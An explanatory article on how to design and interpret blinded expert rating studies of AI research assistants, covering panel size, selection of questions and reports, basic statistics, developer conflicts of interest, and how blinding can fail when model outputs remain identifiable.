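# Blinded expert ratings of AI research assistants: how to design them, how many raters they need and what the scores can show

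## What a blinded expert rating study is

In a blinded expert rating study, several AI research assistants answer the same research questions, and experts in the field judge the reports without knowing which system wrote each one, or whether a human did. The experts either score every report on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 (an absolute rating), or say which of two reports on the same question is better (a pairwise comparison). Companies publish such studies to show that their product beats its rivals. Academic groups use them to test new systems and to check cheaper evaluation methods.

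A research assistant, or "system" for short, is an AI product or agent that searches, analyses and writes a report in answer to a research question. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system usually works. It splits the question into steps, searches for sources, chooses further searches based on earlier results, and combines the findings into one document. The document may be a literature review, a research overview or a draft paper, and it tends to be long. Most of the 2025 systems in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) averaged more than ten thousand characters a report, and a few averaged several tens of thousands.

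### Why a long report has no answer key

Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a research request may have no list of right answers. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sound but different reports on Japan's elderly consumer market from 2020 to 2050. One estimates total demand under three scenarios and tests how much the forecast depends on assumptions about income and spending. The other divides older consumers into groups, such as people living alone who may need home care and active retirees who may want to travel, and looks for business opportunities in each. Both reports do what the request asked, and which one is better depends on whether the reader wants to size the market or enter it. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls a standard answer to questions of this sort "almost impossible" to establish.

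Errors are also hard to find because they are scattered through the text. A report may contain hundreds of separate claims, and one wrong figure does not make the rest worthless. A report can also leave out the most important line of research even when every sentence in it is true.

The rest is judgment, and experts' judgments differ. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five annotators rank reports overall and mark them on separate qualities. One annotator's rankings followed their own marks for relevance and coverage. Another gave much more weight to whether the citations backed the claims, and neither was mistaken.

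### Rubrics and claim checks

Expert rating has two main alternatives. One is the automatic benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with software that scores each report against a rubric, or list of criteria. DEER has 50 report-writing tasks. An LLM judge (a language model used in place of the human expert) scores each report on 101 fixed rubric items, using a specialist's notes on what a good answer to that task should contain. A separate module checks claims against their sources. DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks in 22 fields. Its judge model writes criteria for each task and scores the report relative to a reference report, while a second procedure counts the citations that support their statements.

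Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable. Han and colleagues spend between 50 cents and a dollar to score one report. Hwang and colleagues' annotators needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports. At their average pay of $31 an hour, that comes to about $8 a report, and senior specialists would cost much more.

A rubric's writers must decide in advance what a good report contains, so a useful analysis that nobody foresaw may earn no points. Benchmarks are also validated against expert ratings, the method they are meant to replace. To validate DEER's scores, its developers collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports and measured how well the software matched them. Du and colleagues did the same with three experts per task on 50 tasks. A close match would not show that a benchmark is good if the expert ratings were poor.

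The other alternative is to check each claim against the evidence. This establishes whether individual sentences are true, but not whether the report as a whole is good. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that a factuality check can flag an unsupported statement but cannot penalise missing knowledge.

Even specialists find claim checking hard. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level experts to verify claims in reports on questions from their own fields, where a single claim can take hours to check. The researchers included hidden test claims that they already knew to be correct or incorrect, and four in five of these contained a deliberate error. Working unaided, the experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which an AI agent disputed existing verdicts, giving evidence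 for its own, and the experts decided each dispute.

An expert rating a whole report for general quality has far less time for each sentence than those specialists had, and will probably miss more errors. Some studies do not require raters to verify every technical claim. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), for example, the three evaluators assessed literature support, organisation, analytical writing and completeness. A report can therefore receive a high rating and still contain a fair number of false sentences.

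### The grid

Any such study has five parts: systems, questions, reports, raters and quality dimensions. The reports can be arranged in a table with a column for each system and a row for each question. Each cell holds one report, or several if the system answered the question more than once. The raters, who together make up the panel, read some or all of the reports and score each on one or more dimensions, such as accuracy, depth or usefulness.

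In the simplest design, every rater reads everything. In *Confidence without consensus?*, a study of human and AI abstracts in urology, eight urologists each read all 60 abstracts, which gave 480 observations. An abstract takes a minute or two to read, but long reports take much longer, so most studies of research assistants collect only some of the possible ratings or comparisons. Wu and colleagues collected 360 reports from nine systems on 40 questions, which made 1,440 possible pairs of reports on the same question. Human annotators compared 80 of those pairs.

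Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used an even sparser design in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. For each medical question, they picked two of four systems at random and showed both answers to a physician in the matching specialty. They collected 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions, fewer than two per question and about eight per physician. Published panels range from two experts, as in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), to the roughly 150 in Feng and colleagues' study. The CoDaS study, with fifteen experts, is towards the lower end.

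Gaps in the grid can bias the comparison unless they fall at random. In *Deep Academic Survey*, one rival system could write only about computer science, so 21 topics have reports from three systems and nine have reports from two. A plain average over all topics would therefore compare systems on different sets of topics.

Even in a full grid, a single mean score can obscure differences between questions and between raters. The invented example below has two systems, three questions and three raters. Each cell gives System A's score out of 5, then System B's.

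| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 5, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 4 | +1.33 |
| Question 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | −0.33 |
| Question 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | −0.33 |
| Mean gap (A minus B) | +0.67 | +0.67 | −0.67 | +0.22 |

System A averages 3.56 and System B 3.33, but all of A's lead comes from Question 1. On the other two questions no rater scored A higher than B, and Rater 3 favours B overall. Someone writing a press release could still use the averages to report that experts preferred A.

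Rater 2 is harsher than Rater 1 by 1.33 points on average, yet both put A ahead by 0.67. Harshness cancels out of the comparison when every rater scores both systems. Differences in which system raters favour, such as Rater 3's opposite preference, do not cancel out and are called rater-by-system variance. The swing from Question 1 to the other questions is question-by-system variance. A may be better at questions like the first, or it may have produced an unusually good report that time, and this design cannot separate the two explanations.

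Published results often give only summary figures. In *QUEST* (2026), four annotators ranked reports from four systems on 100 tasks, with system names hidden. Gemini's research assistant had an average rank of 2.09 and QUEST had 2.29, where lower is better. The gap of 0.20 could reflect a slight preference that all four annotators shared on most tasks or a strong preference in one annotator, and readers can't tell which from the averages.

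### Three claims a study might support

The most modest conclusion is that the panel preferred these particular reports by A to those by B. The scores are direct evidence for this. The main risk is that the preference comes from one or two unusual raters, and having a reasonable number of raters deals with that.

Readers usually want to know whether the systems differ on questions of this kind in general, including questions that weren't in the study. Showing that takes many questions, chosen to represent a larger set that can be described, and it helps to have more than one report from each system per question. Adding raters is not enough, because a hundred experts reading the same three pairs of reports would show very precisely which of those reports experts prefer, but little about how the systems would compare on a fourth question.

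*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a statistical framework published by the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction. It separates "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". The news site Executive Gov summarizes the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar questions. Generalizability theory, which comes from older work on educational and psychological testing, concerns how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others the researcher would have accepted equally. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies this theory to ratings by language models and divides the variation in scores by source.

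The choice of questions can change the results substantially. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the specialised clinical tool OpenEvidence won more comparisons on accuracy than it lost, by 24.7 percentage points on questions from its own users and 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. How large a lead a reader can expect depends on which set is closer to their own questions.

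The strongest claim is that one system helps researchers more than another. The outcome is then the effect on the researcher's work, such as how long it takes, how many errors survive and how good the finished paper is. Elicit, which sells a research assistant, had 17 researchers with doctorates grade nearly 150 reports and estimate how many hours each tool would save them on a systematic review. It concluded that its reports save more time than competing tools. But an estimate made after reading a report is a forecast, and it can be wrong if the rater underestimates the time needed for checking. Participants in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) found that AI sped up parts of their work with the literature but shifted effort towards verification and interpretation. The unexplored questions listed in *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) include how much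 time AI takes when checking is included and how it affects the quality of the final review.

To find out whether an AI research assistant really helps researchers, we would have to observe them at work, ideally in a randomised trial that gives some researchers one system and some the other. A blinded rating study, however large, doesn't provide this evidence. Roughly similar trials exist for other kinds of software. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviews experiments that compare people making decisions with and without an algorithm's help.

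### The statistics in plain words

A handful of statistical ideas do most of the work in judging these studies, and the invented table is enough to explain them.

The gaps between the systems on the three questions in the table are +1.33, −0.33 and −0.33 points. Their mean, or ordinary average, is 0.22 points. Spread is how far individual values lie from the mean, and it is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is 0.96 points here. That is more than four times the mean gap, which suggests that the average does not describe any of the questions very well.

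The standard error is how much the average gap would typically vary if someone repeated the study with a fresh set of questions. For independent values, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values, here 0.96/√3, or 0.56. Halving it therefore takes four times as many questions. Treating all nine pairs of scores in the table as independent would shrink the standard error to 0.36, but three raters reading the same two reports are not three separate tests of the systems. Such ratings are clustered, and ignoring this makes a study look more precise than it is.

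A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range of plausible values. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. With a few dozen questions or more, the interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With three questions, the estimate of the spread is so uncertain that the interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors either side. For the invented study, it runs from −2.2 to +2.6, which rules out very little on a five-point scale.

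The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the systems were equally good. For the invented study it is about 0.73. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the systems are equal.

In Feng and colleagues' results, OpenEvidence had a margin of 24.7 points on accuracy, with an interval from 18.4 to 30.8 and a p-value below 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 lost slightly more comparisons than it won. Its margin was −1.5 points, with an interval from −9.3 to 6.3 and a p-value of 0.70, so the data fit a modest deficit, a modest lead or no difference. Intervals often span zero even when the headline numbers favour one side. For example, the automatic evaluator that Wu and colleagues built agreed with human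 preferences on 86.25% of pairs, against 83.75% for a simpler method, but the interval for that difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 points.

Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose a study has a standard error of 0.25 points and one system is better by half a point. The estimate will reach significance only about half the time, so if one team finds a difference, a second team running the same study could easily conclude that there is none. When a study with low power finds no significant difference, it is sensible to check the width of its confidence interval before concluding that the systems do not differ.

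## Choosing the questions, the reports and the experts

The choice of questions, reports and experts can bias a study before anyone gives a score. The questions may suit one system, someone may have picked reports because they came out well, or the experts may want a particular company to win. A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for these biases, and collecting more ratings of the same kind narrows the interval without removing them.

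### Questions

Experts often write the questions whose answers they later judge. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* to test Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes research hypotheses and plans. Seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 research goals in their own fields and later rated the systems' answers to 11 of them.

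Experts who rate answers to their own questions know what they wanted from the answer and which ideas their field has already tried. But the questions then cover only what a few people care about. Each question also has its own judge, so a low score may mean that the system handled the topic badly or that the expert dislikes the kind of idea it tends to produce.

Questions written by the developer are riskier, because even an honest developer will think first of the kinds of request it has spent months on. A random sample from a log of real requests is usually better, provided the requests don't come from one competitor's users, as they did in Feng and colleagues' study.

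Whoever writes the questions should fix and date the list before anyone runs a system. Otherwise someone can easily replace a question that produced an embarrassing report, perhaps honestly believing that the question was badly worded. If any questions drop out later, readers need to know which and why. In their account of the expert ratings, Gottweis and colleagues don't explain why they left out four of the 15 goals. The reason may be ordinary, such as an expert being too busy, but leaving out four goals would be enough to change the order of closely matched systems.

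The questions should also look like the ones people will ask. Each of the Google goals had a title, a set of aims, preferred disease areas, desired features of the solution and limits on laboratory techniques, but many users type only a sentence or two. A detailed brief tests whether a system can satisfy many constraints at once, while a short request tests how well it guesses what the user left out. A system could easily be good at one and poor at the other.

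When the task is to produce something new, a system can find an answer that is already on the web and present it as its own idea. Gottweis and colleagues avoided this in one test by using a discovery that microbiologists had made but not yet published, about how certain mobile genetic elements spread between bacterial species. Co-Scientist ranked the correct mechanism first among its hypotheses.

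The researchers describe the input as "minimal background information". According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), it consisted of the research question, the introduction and the list of references. An introduction or reference list prepared by someone who knows the answer can point towards it without stating it. The result still has some value, but readers need the exact prompt to judge how much of the work the system did.

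### Reports

A product name covers many different systems. The model behind the product changes every few months, the paid plan may use a better model than the free one, and settings such as reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of product. A study should therefore record the version, date, plan, settings and exact prompt for every report.

An AI agent's settings can make a large difference to the quality of its reports. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an agent carry out research projects and write them up. In pilot runs using Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off, the agent skimmed the literature and returned barely readable papers within a few days. With reasoning set to extra-high, the same model reviewed the literature properly and wrote much better, though still not well. Anyone comparing one system at its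 highest setting with another at its default could mistake a difference in settings for a difference between products.

It is fair to use either the best public setting for every system or the default for every system, since the default is what most customers get. Either choice can still be disputed. Cong Lu, who helped create a system called AI Scientist, objected in a *Nature* news story, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), that the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study had too few guardrails, and that a more tightly controlled setup would easily have fixed some of its failures. Kirgis and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by repeating one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its maker's own software, where they saw most of the same failures.

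The same system can also write a good report on one run and a poor one on the next, even for the same question. Two or three runs per question would show how much the quality varies, but they would double or triple the experts' reading, so a reasonable compromise is to repeat only some of the questions.

However many runs there are, the study needs a rule, set in advance, for which ones the raters see. It can use the first completed run or one picked at random. The rule should also define a technical failure and set how many retries each system gets. Without it, someone can run their own system five times and submit the best report, which raters would then compare with a typical report from another system.

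Kirgis and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI-written papers sent to peer review. Generating a paper takes little effort, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. The AI Scientist team did disclose how many it submitted. It entered three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

Selection can change what the ratings mean even when it is openly reported. In a second evaluation of Co-Scientist, Gottweis and colleagues started with 2,300 approved drugs and 33 types of cancer, or about 76,000 possible pairs. They kept only pairs that the system's own reviewer had scored at least 4 out of 5 and that passed a check against a database of cancer genes. An oncologist then removed the proposals that looked clinically implausible or fell outside the raters' expertise.

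Six cancer specialists from a single institution read the 78 proposals that remained after screening and mostly agreed with favourable statements about them. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may explain some of this approval, and that doctors from one hospital may share a local outlook. The ratings apply to the combined work of Co-Scientist and an experienced oncologist. People may well use the system that way, but a rival system would be at a serious disadvantage if the same raters saw its unfiltered output.

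### Experts

An expert's field has to match the report's topic fairly closely, and "biology" is too broad a category to match on. An economist can see that a report on river ecology is badly organised, but is unlikely to notice that it omits the field's most important paper. It also helps to ask raters how confident they are in each score, as machine-learning conferences do, because the analyst can then check whether the result holds for the scores raters felt sure about.

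In the 11-goal evaluation of Co-Scientist, the experts had written the goals themselves, so their expertise matched them about as closely as possible. All seven had doctorates and worked as postdoctoral researchers or faculty members. They ranked the outputs of four systems for each goal and scored them for novelty and impact, without knowing which system had produced each output. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, and scored 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

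This is a very small lead. When an expert ranks four systems without ties, the four ranks always average 2.5, and a clear favourite would have an average near 1. All three of Co-Scientist's averages are whole numbers divided by 11, which is consistent with each goal having one judge. If so, its ranks add up to 26, compared with 27.5 for an average system, and it would have been worse than average if the experts had ranked it one place lower on two goals. The error bars on the published chart don't make this obvious because they show "probable errors", which are normally about a third as long as the arms of a 95% interval.

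Google's original announcement, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025), noted that the sample was small. The full paper calls for further studies before anyone draws "any reliable conclusions", but its methods section says the numbers of research goals, including the 11, were chosen "to ensure robust statistical averaging".

*Nature* published the paper on 19 May 2026, the day Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced a version for individual researchers. The expert comparison still used 11 goals and compared the system with OpenAI's o1 and two Gemini 2.0 models, which newer models had long since overtaken. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, had told Horizons in 2025 that the study was "more of a showcase paper". That seems a fair description of the expert ratings. The paper's laboratory experiments provide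 evidence that doesn't depend on those ratings.

Independence from the developer is a matter of degree. Employees and investors are plainly unsuitable, but collaborators, enthusiastic users and people who helped design the product also have reasons to be generous. In the evaluation of Kosmos, an AI system for scientific research, scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and found 79.4% of them supported, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated*. The more striking claim, that one long run was worth about six months of a researcher's time, is less reliable because it came from collaborators. They may know better than anyone how long the work would have taken, but they may also want the project to look like a success.

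Few specialists will read long reports carefully for nothing, so payment is hard to avoid. It does less harm if the fee is fixed in advance, does not depend on the scores and comes through an organisation with no product in the comparison. A fee per report rewards skimming, so an hourly rate with a sensible limit on hours is safer.

Workload matters for the same reason. A rater with 12 reports would need more than three hours to read them at the pace of Hwang and colleagues' annotators, and few people read the twelfth report as carefully as the first. Splitting the work into several sessions is better, as is varying the order of the reports so that no system always comes last.

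### Elicit's test of its own product

Elicit's evaluation of its research reports, published in 2025, involved nearly all of these choices. The 17 evaluators came from fields including neuroscience, economics, speech therapy and ecology, and none was an active Elicit user when recruited. They chose their own questions and rated 29 reports from Elicit and 120 from five competitors.

| Tool | Reports rated | Overall quality (0 to 10) |
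|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 29 | 7.3 |
| Undermind | 29 | 6.8 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 28 | 6.1 |
| Ai2 Scholar QA | 26 | 5.4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 26 | 4.6 |
| Google Gemini Deep Research | 11 | 3.9 |

The ChatGPT version ran on o3-mini-high and the Google version on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these scores are historical and not a sound basis for choosing a product today. The design is still worth studying because companies continue to run tests like this one.

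Letting specialists ask about their own work gave Elicit realistic questions and judges who knew the subject. It also meant that each specialist contributed fewer than two questions on average, so the study cannot separate the effect of evaluators' tastes from the effect of their topics.

Elicit mentions no blinding, and its evaluators could not have been blinded because it asked them to generate the reports themselves, using the best paid version of each tool. Their comments confirm that they knew which tool they were rating. One complained that Perplexity's citations opened in a new tab, and another that Gemini had agreed to write a scientific review and then cited mostly news articles.

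The evaluators were also supposed to get a report "roughly equivalent to Elicit's" from each competitor. This makes Elicit's format the standard, which puts a tool at a disadvantage if it answers best in two pages or through a series of follow-up questions.

The number of reports per tool was uneven too. Elicit reports around 25 to 30 evaluations for each competitor, although Gemini had only 11. Its significance tests correctly compared tools on the same questions, but its charts show Elicit's average over 29 questions next to Gemini's average over 11. If those 11 questions were unusually hard, Gemini's 3.9 is too low.

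Before the main study, Elicit dropped five other products, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Consensus, because early evaluations suggested that they fell far short of what researchers needed. This probably did little harm, because removing weak products left Elicit facing stronger competition on average, and the same early work led it to add Undermind, which came second. Dropping a strong rival would have been more worrying, and readers have to trust the early evaluations to rule that out. The study also cannot support any claim about the excluded products.

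Elicit used the same evaluators for several rounds, so they saw its reports improve from one version to the next and may well have rewarded that progress in their ratings. If the company also used their comments to revise the product, it was fitting its reports to the preferences of these 17 people, and a new panel might be less impressed. A developer can safely use one panel while building the product if it recruits a new one for the final test.

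Elicit's lead depended heavily on what it asked the evaluators. They estimated that an Elicit report would save them a median of 16 hours on a systematic review, against 12 for Undermind and 6 for ChatGPT. Individual estimates ranged from zero to 960 hours (about six months of full-time work), which suggests that the evaluators did not all understand the question the same way.

The gap nearly closed on narrower questions. Each evaluator picked the five most important claims in a report and rated their accuracy. Elicit averaged 4.3 out of 5, and ChatGPT and Ai2 Scholar QA both averaged 4.2. Undermind scored 4.0 on whether the citations supported those claims, and Elicit scored 3.8. Elicit says it expects to do better on the less important claims, but nobody had checked those.

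This pattern has two plausible explanations. Elicit's reports had real advantages that the accuracy of five claims doesn't measure, such as tables comparing studies and quotations from the cited passages, and the evaluators often praised these. Goodwill can also affect a general impression more easily than a judgment about whether one sentence is correct. Because the evaluators knew which report came from the company paying them, the study can't show how much of the pattern came from these advantages and how much from goodwill.

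Much of this criticism is possible only because Elicit published the details. It listed the small samples, the payment and the repeated use of the same evaluators as limitations, and said what competitors did better, such as finding a wider range of papers. It argued that payment had not distorted the results, since evaluators sometimes rated competitors higher and gave reasons for every score. This rules out crude favouritism, but evaluators could still have tended to add half a point to Elicit's scores, which is the size of its lead over Undermind.

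A better version would not have taken much more work. The evaluators could have submitted their questions in advance, and someone else could have run every tool on the same day, put the reports into one format and removed the tools' names.

### One judge who knows the question, or many who know it less well

Kirgis and colleagues gave each report to someone who had spent months on the same question, a method they call "shadow evaluation". They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an AI agent six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each one. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's attempts as if they were conference submissions.

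One question was whether researchers can control a chatbot's personality by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The authors gave the first attempt 2 out of 6, with a confidence of 4 out of 5, and the second 1 out of 6, with a confidence of 5 out of 5.

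The second review, by Viet Nguyen, shows what a judge who knows the field well can add. The agent had tried several ways of using the model's inner workings to detect the problem. When these failed, it concluded that no such method could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". Nguyen also recognised parts of the paper as a weaker version of existing work, and pointed out that the agent's own alternative did much worse on real data than on artificial data. A reader from a neighbouring field might have missed these problems and taken it for a careful paper with a negative result.

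AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults to the agent, but had listed them among many minor complaints and usually returned a "weak reject". The authors knew which problems were fatal. They could also give credit that an outsider could not, noting that the agent's first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

That familiarity is also a source of bias, because someone who has spent months on one solution may undervalue a different one. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they were co-authors of the study that reported the scores. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this, and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The conflict of interest here favoured low scores, unlike the one at Elicit, which favoured high scores for the product under test.

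The team also helped the agent by extending its deadline by a day, asking it to rewrite its papers more clearly, and not sending the authors the weakest pilot papers. The rejections are fairly convincing because the agent had this help and the reviews identified specific faults. They are much less informative about AI research in general, because there were only two questions, both from machine learning and both demanding enough for a top conference.

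A single judge's rating also doesn't show whether a second judge would agree. NeurIPS measured this kind of disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions to accept or reject. A second judge would probably agree with a score of 1 out of 6 that came with detailed reasons, but might not agree that one system is slightly better than another.

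Larger panels can measure this disagreement. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) drew on enough scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses to train a model that predicts which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. In biology, the model was right 69% of the time on novelty and 62% on feasibility, compared with 50% for guessing. That was still better than the scientists' agreement with one another. One scientist's preference is therefore a weak guide to another's, and a study with one judge per question cannot show this.

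A panel can also cover far more topics. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), 25 people, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared research plans from two versions of a model on 100 machine-learning goals. The in-depth review that Kirgis and colleagues wanted takes days per paper, so they covered only two papers.

Averaging a panel's ratings doesn't remove an error that all its members make. If 50 people each spend ten minutes on a report, they may all miss the same invented result, and their close agreement will look like strong evidence that the report is sound. In-depth review by specialists is more useful when the main worry is a serious mistake that only a specialist would catch, while having more raters is more useful when the systems are close in quality and the aim is to find out which one researchers generally prefer.

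A study with a moderate budget can have some of both by recruiting two or three specialists for each question, and different specialists for different questions. Shadow evaluations could move toward this design. According to Huxiu, Kapoor's team is collecting more papers, and each new paper brings a question and people qualified to judge it. The two papers in the first study had seven and four authors. If each future paper's authors scored the AI's attempt separately before discussing it, the team would learn how far even the best-informed judges disagree.

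## Hiding which system wrote each report

Elicit's evaluators and Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers knew who or what had written each report, and this may have affected their scores. Blinding is meant to remove that knowledge, but with long AI-written reports it usually removes only part of it, so a careful study also measures how much the raters still know.

### What a name does to a score

People rate the same content lower when they believe that a machine made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several experiments that show this. In one, readers favoured news articles labelled as human-written over identical computer-written versions, even when the computer-written ones had scored higher for credibility without labels. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) measures this effect by showing some evaluators true labels, some no labels and some swapped labels. The texts stay the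 same, so a difference in ratings has to come from the label.

A general dislike of AI writing matters a great deal when one of the reports is by a human, but it does little harm when every report comes from an AI, because it then lowers all the scores by about the same amount. Brand names are a problem in either case. A rater who subscribes to a product may be loyal to it or tired of its faults, and one who has just read that a new model is the best in the world may think its report has more depth than it does.

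LLM judges need blinding too. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers rated otherwise identical papers lower when a statement disclosed that an AI agent had done part of the research, but not when the statement disclosed only AI assistance.

### Who should be kept in the dark

Raters can be blinded to more than the systems' names. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), the psychiatrists who rated the transcripts knew only that the study compared two conversational systems. They did not know which one the researchers expected to do better, or that the transcripts came in pairs based on the same scenario.

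The people who prepare the reports make many small decisions, such as whether to repair a broken table or whether an odd closing sentence is part of the report. Someone who knows which report their employer's system wrote may repair that one more carefully. The preparers should not also rate the reports, because someone who copied an answer from a chat window may well remember where it came from.

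The analyst decides which ratings to exclude and which statistical model to use, and can easily find good reasons for the choice that helps a favoured system. To guard against this, Feng and colleagues wrote the analysis plan in advance and scrambled the systems' identities before their statistician saw the data.

### The procedure

A study can do all this with ordinary office software and at least one person who neither rates nor analyses.

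1. Save an untouched copy of every report and give each one a random code.
2. Remove product names, logos, file names, document metadata, search counters and closing offers of further help. Search the text as well, because systems sometimes name themselves, and web links can carry a product's name in a tracking tag.
3. Put all the reports into one template, with the same font, heading styles, bullets and table design.
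4. Convert the citations to one style without changing any claim.
5. Draw a separate random order for each rater. In pairwise comparisons, randomise which report appears on the left.
6. Give the key that links codes to systems to the person who neither rates nor analyses.
7. Fix the exclusions and run the full analysis on the codes. Only then open the key.

The labels should change from question to question. If the same system is always "Report B", a rater who dislikes its first report may expect to dislike the next one. *Deep Academic Survey* changed which letter each system got by topic, and withheld both the key and the software's own scores until the evaluators had submitted their decisions.

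Citations are the hardest step to get right. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public platform where researchers vote on pairs of answers about the scientific literature. A language model rewrites each answer so that citations become bracketed numbers at the end of the sentence, with instructions to change as little as possible. If a sentence makes two claims with a source for each, moving both numbers to the end hides which source supports which claim. A language model may also correct a mistake without flagging it. It is safer to convert the citations with a simple script and then automatically compare the wording before and after, so that a person can check any report whose other words have changed.

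Randomising the positions of the answers protects the comparison if raters tend to favour one side. On SciArena, answer B won 9,392 votes and answer A 9,107, or 50.8% against 49.2% of the votes that picked a winner. Even a much larger preference for one side would not have favoured any particular model, provided each model appeared equally often in both positions.

### Why the identity leaks anyway

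The wording and layout of a response can reveal which language model wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models wrote a response, using 10,000 responses from each. It was right 97.1% of the time on new responses, against 20% for guessing. When they replaced all the words with "xxx" and left only the layout, such as headings, bold text and bullets, a classifier still identified the model 73.1% of the time.

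Disguising the text did surprisingly little to hide which system wrote it. After another model paraphrased the responses, their sources could still be identified with 91.4% accuracy. Only summarising each response in one paragraph made a large difference, cutting accuracy to 58.1%, but raters can't judge a long report from a one-paragraph summary.

These were 2024 models answering general questions, and human raters aren't trained on thousands of examples as a classifier is. Some people also recognise AI writing better than others. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reports that people on average do not reliably beat chance at telling AI content from human content. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired annotators who often write with language models, and a majority vote of five of them misclassified only one of 300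 articles. Four human reviewers of research proposals in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) fell in between. They recognised 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human ones, though individual results varied widely. The strongest AI reviewers classified all 32 proposals correctly, so deleting names may do very little to blind an LLM judge.

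Experts who agree to rate AI research assistants probably include many regular users, who will be closer to Russell's annotators than to the average person. Telling one AI product from another is a different task from telling AI writing from human writing, but a daily user of one assistant has seen many of its tables and stock phrases, and may only need to recognise that assistant's reports.

Removing every clue to a system's identity would also remove some of what the experts need to judge. Length, headings and tables help to identify a system, but they also affect how easily a researcher can find things in its report. Converting Elicit's tables comparing studies to plain paragraphs would have hidden a real advantage. Citations can also help to identify a system, but a good rater should take their quality into account. Zhao and colleagues found that SciArena voters favoured answers whose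 citations supported the text and marked down those whose citations did not.

A sensible rule is to standardise how the reports look without changing what each system included. For example, tables stay as tables but all get the same borders. Some clues to which system wrote each report will remain, and researchers then have to find out how much they reveal.

### What Feng and colleagues' design showed about leakage

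The medical comparison by Feng and colleagues covers short clinical answers, not long research reports, but it documents its blinding unusually well. The 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers collected the answers through each company's programming interface, and custom software displayed them in the same format, randomizing which answer appeared on the left and which on the right.

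The researchers suspected that citations could give a system away, because each system tends to cite different sources in its own style. They therefore randomly assigned physicians, two to one, to see either the text alone or the text with its citations. Each physician kept the same display throughout. Separately, the researchers compared physicians who had an OpenEvidence account with those who didn't. The table gives OpenEvidence's lead in each group, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

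| Dimension | Text only | Text with citations | Account holders | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 22.6 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 28.7 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 44.3 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 59.7 | 40.6 | 33.7 |

OpenEvidence led on every dimension with the citations hidden, so raters recognising its citations cannot explain the whole result. They could still have recognised it by its wording, which the text-only display left unchanged.

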